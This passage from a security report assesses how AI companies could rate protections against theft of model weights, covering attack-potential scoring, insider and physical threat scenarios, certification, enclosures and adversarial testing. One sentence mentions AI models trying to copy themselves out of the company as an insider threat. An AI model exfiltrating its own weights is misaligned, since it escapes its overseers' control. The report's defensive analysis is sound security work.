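Accelerators must provide a secure element for keys, memory isolation, attestation, encrypted connections and tamper protection, but they do not need a certificate. Instead, the AI company tests a sample before accepting a delivery, checking, for example, that the server cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These checks resemble FIPS 140 testing more than an AVA_VAN evaluation, because they do not measure how hard the protections are to defeat.

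The Common Criteria appear only in a passage quoted from NIST, which recommends parts of ISO/IEC 15408 as reading on security design. The draft could have required AVA_VAN.5 for the accelerator's secure element, a small component similar to products that laboratories already evaluate. But this would add to the preparation time, because chip makers have to include security features before they finalise a design, and certification can then take years, as the Luna K7's did.

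Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that Level 3 is enough even for the encryptors. They consider NSA Type 1 certification, which is available to the US government and its contractors, a higher standard, and list the choice between the two as an open question. They assume attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and up to $1 billion, well beyond the adversaries NIST lists for FIPS 140.

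## Scoring the theft of model weights

No laboratory has published an attack potential score for the theft of an AI model's weights. The three scores below are this report's thought experiments. They use the CEM's general table and do not assume a particular product or weakness.

| Factor | State operation | Employee with legitimate access | Physical attack at a hosting site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 19 | 1 | 4 |
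| Expertise | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 7 | 0 or 11 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Equipment | 9 | 0 | 0 or 4 |
| **Total** | **53** | **5 or 16** | **17 or 21** |
| **Highest grade the product meets** | **AVA_VAN.5** | **None or AVA_VAN.3** | **AVA_VAN.3 or AVA_VAN.4** |

### A state operation

In the first case, experts from several fields work for more than six months. They have sensitive information about the product, at least a month of access and several kinds of specially made equipment. The attack scores 53 points, 4 below the maximum. A product that this attack defeats can still pass AVA_VAN.5, although SL5 is meant to stop this kind of attacker.

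The certificate would be accurate, but a company that expects a state to attack would learn very little from it.

The table also fails to separate states from much weaker attackers. If a criminal group's expert needs three months, restricted information, specialised equipment and two weeks of access, the attack scores 27 points. RAND places the criminal group at SL3 and the state at SL5, but the CEM puts both attacks in the same band.

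### An employee with legitimate access

In the second case, an employee who already works with the weights copies them within a week, using ordinary skills, standard equipment and less than a day of access. The employee's knowledge is difficult to rate. One evaluator might give it 0 points because the employee already has the information. The total would then be 5 points, and the product would fail every grade. Another evaluator might follow the CEM's definitions, which depend on how closely the developer guards the information, and give 11 points for critical knowledge. The same theft would then total 16 points, enough for AVA_VAN.3.

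The two results differ because the table assumes the attacker is an outsider. Points for knowledge reflect how hard it is to obtain information the developer keeps secret, and an insider usually already has access to it through their job.

In practice, an evaluation might never produce either score. If the company allowed the employee to copy the weights, the product worked as intended and the theft violated none of its security requirements. The security target can also assume that authorised staff are trustworthy, which excludes the insider from the evaluation. If the evaluation does include the insider, the product fails.

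Companies can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve sensitive operations. Thiergart and colleagues want at least one of the two to come from the most heavily vetted group of staff whenever the operation involves weights. They also quote NIST's advice to rotate the duty, which makes collusion harder.

The CEM's table adds no points for any of this. Several proficient people still count as proficient, so two colluding employees score the same 5 points as one. Evaluators might add time for finding an accomplice, but the CEM's definition of elapsed time does not mention it.

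This is a serious omission if recruiting staff is among the easier ways to steal from an AI company. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts rated human intelligence operations and exploiting weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly feasible ways to steal AI techniques for attackers at every level, from amateurs to leading states. The finding may apply less to weights, which fewer people need to handle.

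The insider may also be an AI model. Thiergart and colleagues include models that try to copy themselves out of the company among the threats, but leave specific defences to a later draft. A model already running on the company's machines could score as low as the employee.

### A physical attack at a hosting site

In the third case, an expert with restricted information spends up to a month attacking a server in place, and needs access to it for less than a month. The attack scores 17 points with standard equipment and 21 with specialised equipment. The attacks on server memory published in 2025 used equipment that cost less than $1,000, which suggests the lower score is realistic.

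The rating for access can change the result much more:

| Access | Standard equipment | Specialised equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 13 (AVA_VAN.2) | 17 (AVA_VAN.3) |
| Easy | 14 (AVA_VAN.3) | 18 (AVA_VAN.3) |
| Moderate | 17 (AVA_VAN.3) | 21 (AVA_VAN.4) |
| Difficult | 23 (AVA_VAN.4) | 27 (AVA_VAN.5) |
| None | Attack excluded | Attack excluded |

The first row could apply to a server on a customer's own premises, where the customer is the attacker. The last row could apply to a site where guards would interrupt the attack. The SL5 draft, for example, calls for a response to alarms within 5 minutes if protected material is accessible in the room, or 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. That would leave an intruder little time, but an authorized technician would not set off the alarm.

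A chip maker usually cannot get a better score by relying on such guards. Under Common Criteria guidance, evaluators should not rule out an attack because of patrols if they do not know the product's physical environment. The maker can instead list a secure site as an assumption in the security target, as in the Luna K7's evaluation. But then someone else has to check the site, and the AVA_VAN grade does not reflect the result.

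### Requiring certificates for components

The quickest option is to require certificates for the components that laboratories already know how to evaluate. An AI company could demand AVA_VAN.5 for the HSMs that protect its encryption keys, and certified TPMs for its servers. The requirements for these components are kept up to date. Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025), for example, is a new version of the profile for TPMs in personal computers.

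At least one AI accelerator, NVIDIA's H100, has a certificate too. According to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, it is FIPS 140 certificate number 5446 at Level 2, which requires tamper evidence but no tamper response. A buyer also has to check the security policy to see whether the module's boundary includes the memory that holds the weights.

The H100's FIPS 140 validation took at least 23 months. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* lists the H100 as under test from 22 February 2024. The January 2026 list in NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026) ends at number 5151, so the H100's certificate must be more recent. NVIDIA was already selling its next generation of chips, Blackwell, before the validation ended.

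NVIDIA is continuing to seek FIPS 140 validation for newer products. A module named after the company's Vera generation joined the CMVP's queue on 21 August 2026 and reached the review stage on 16 September, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

Chip makers can also build in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data centre processors and accelerators. Thales, which sells HSMs to companies that use it, says Caliptra is relevant to cloud providers that want FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certification for the encrypted link between chips.

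Requiring component certificates is a sensible minimum, since it excludes products with known or easily found flaws. It would not have changed the outcome for the dishonest employee, who uses certified components as their makers intended. A company could also buy only certified components and still leave the decrypted weights exposed between them.

### A protection profile for AI accelerators

The smartcard industry wrote its own scoring table because the general one did not suit its products, and makers of AI accelerators could do the same. With a protection profile and a points table for accelerators, chip makers would know the requirements before they finalised a design, and buyers could compare chips.

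A common profile would also strengthen the buyers' position. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that AI companies have little leverage over suppliers because so few companies make the hardware. A supplier has a harder time refusing a requirement that all its large customers share.

The Common Criteria allow such a profile. The CEM accepts that some types of product may need factors other than the usual five. A profile may also include the attacker's motivation in the attack potential if it supplies a way to measure it. A profile for accelerators could therefore include the value of the weights, which the standard table leaves out.

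The closest existing document appears to be NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026). An early description of its scope, NIAP's *General-Purpose Computing Platform Protection Profile* (2020), lists host processors, management controllers and TPMs. These components matter for protecting weights, but the accelerator's memory needs its own requirements.

Whoever writes the protection profile would first have to decide which components it covers. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) confirms that NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on a TEE in the server's processor. If the profile covered only the accelerator, it would have to assume that this TEE is secure, but the memory attacks of 2025 broke both Intel's and AMD's TEEs. If it covered both the accelerator and the processor, two competing companies would have to open their designs to the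 same evaluation or rely on each other's certificates.

Another problem is that a new accelerator generation could arrive before laboratories finished evaluating the last one, and evaluators would need time to build up a catalogue of attacks like the one for smartcards. A profile is unlikely to help with the chips that AI companies are buying now, but it is still worth starting soon because chip makers need years to add security features.

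### Tamper-responding enclosures for AI chips

Some proposals would put a protective enclosure around AI chips. A memo on Yoshua Bengio's website (2024) calls for chips that disable themselves when they detect physical tampering, and suggests a "FIPS 140-style active mesh" as one way to detect it. The proposal does not cover securing the chips during assembly and transport. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor that can verify claims about the chips and, if desired, enforce them.

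These proposals mainly concern proving how people use the chips. Disabling a chip may be enough to enforce rules on its use, but to protect the weights, the enclosure has to erase them or their keys before an attacker can read the memory.

Laboratories have certified an enclosure of this kind at the highest FIPS 140 level. sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1* describes a Level 4 device that immediately erases its secrets when someone tampers with the enclosure. NIST's *Certificate #3932* adds that the device manages keys for external users. The certificate was issued under FIPS 140-2 and ran from May 2021 to May 2026. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that the device's successor, the ENFORCER R2, was waiting for a FIPS 140-3 review in September 2025.

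An enclosure for accelerators would be harder to build than one for a key manager. A single accelerator can give off more than a kilowatt of heat, so air or coolant has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. Technicians would also need to replace failed parts, and the enclosure would erase its keys each time they opened it. Putting fewer chips in each enclosure would make repairs less disruptive but require more enclosures.

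### Rating the whole facility

A company could instead have its whole facility rated, including staff, networks and buildings. The SL5 draft would do this through an overlay, which adds to or adjusts the security measures in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue.

The Foundation for American Innovation supports this approach. It examined widely used security standards and concluded that none was designed for data centres that train AI models. For example, conventional standards rely on inspecting traffic at points in a network, but the very fast connections between accelerators have no such points. The standards also do not sufficiently cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that a company saves during training so that it can resume after a failure. A thief who takes a checkpoint has a portable copy of the model. The foundation recommends starting from NIST's high-impact set of measures and adding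 what is missing.

Of the four options, this one best fits the employee and the hosting site, because both results depend on what the company does around the product. Facility ratings would also be useful because outsiders currently know so little. In *Security*, a May talk, Thiergart (2025) could offer only a personal estimate that most leading AI companies were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

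However, a weak overlay could give false confidence. NIST is writing its own overlays for AI, and its draft outline for organisations that use predictive AI assumes systems of moderate impact (NIST, 2026). That starting point may suit an ordinary business, but it is far too low for a company whose weights a state wants to steal.

The SL5 draft is much stricter, but a rating based on it would have two weaknesses. It mostly specifies the measures a site needs, not the effort needed to defeat them, so it has the same limitation as a FIPS 140 level. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager would also accredit the secure area, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A facility rating should require at least as much independence as a Common Criteria or FIPS 140 certificate.

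### Adversarial testing

The fourth option is to hire a skilled team to try to steal the weights. Unlike an evaluation of one component, this test can cover a whole attack, from a deceived employee through a badly configured network to the weights. It can also reveal combinations of weaknesses that no standard covers. NIST's catalogue already includes a requirement for regular tests of whether data can leave a protected system, and the SL5 draft includes it too.

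To avoid risking its real weights, the company could place a dummy file of the same size in the protected area, then measure how much of it the testers took out and how long the company took to notice.

Testers have limits that real attackers do not. They cannot blackmail an employee, and no company will pay for a thousand people to attack it for years. Thiergart suggests that governments support tests by intelligence agencies, which would make the testers more like the expected attacker. But the agencies might not want to reveal their best methods to a private company, and the company might not want to tell them about its defences in detail.

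As in an AVA_VAN evaluation, a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. Two companies could both report that testers failed to steal their weights, even if the tests differed greatly in difficulty.

The most convincing combination would be a facility rating that requires certified components where they exist, and an independent team that checks the rating with adversarial tests. Component certificates alone don't cover insiders, and test results alone are hard to compare. A protection profile for accelerators could later replace the company's own sample tests of its chips.

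### What a rating for weights would have to add

Any such rating should measure **how fast data can leave**. Let *r* be the highest rate at which data can leave the protected area, *D* the time the company needs to detect a theft and stop it, and *U* the size of the smallest useful copy. The share of that copy a thief can take is at most

f = rD / U.

If the smallest useful copy of the weights is 100 gigabytes, a thief who is limited to 1 gigabyte a day and detected after 30 days gets at most 30% of it. Without detection, the theft would take 100 days and score 13 points for time in the CEM's table.

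The SL5 draft does not set a figure for *r*. Each company would choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The draft warns that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output the company needs, and requires other measures if they are not. Since better compression would reduce *U*, the company would have to recalculate its rating periodically.

A rating should also count **how many insiders must cooperate**. Suppose 20 people can copy the weights, the number RAND would allow at SL3, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to steal them, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is willing is

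1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

If every copy needs two people, the chance that at least two are willing is

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 1.7%.

Requiring a second person therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about eleven in this example, while the CEM score stays the same. The 1% is an assumption, and the real benefit could be smaller, because an intelligence agency that recruits one employee can use that person to find another. A rating could still distinguish between sites where taking the weights requires one person, two people from the same team, or people from separate teams.

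**Finer bands above High** would separate the attackers that the CEM groups together. RAND's five classes of attacker could be a starting point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use them to ask what protection a given asset would need against a given attacker. They also accept that a company may choose different levels for its weights and its techniques.

Laboratories could not test the upper bands by carrying out the attacks, but they could test some of the defences directly. An engineer can measure a hardware limit on outgoing data and calculate the minimum time even a state would need to steal the weights over that connection. Nobody can measure the cost of recruiting two trusted employees in the same way, and the limit does not stop someone from walking out with a disk. A rating should therefore give separate results for theft over the network, by insiders and by physical attack, so that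 a strong result for one cannot hide a weak result for another.
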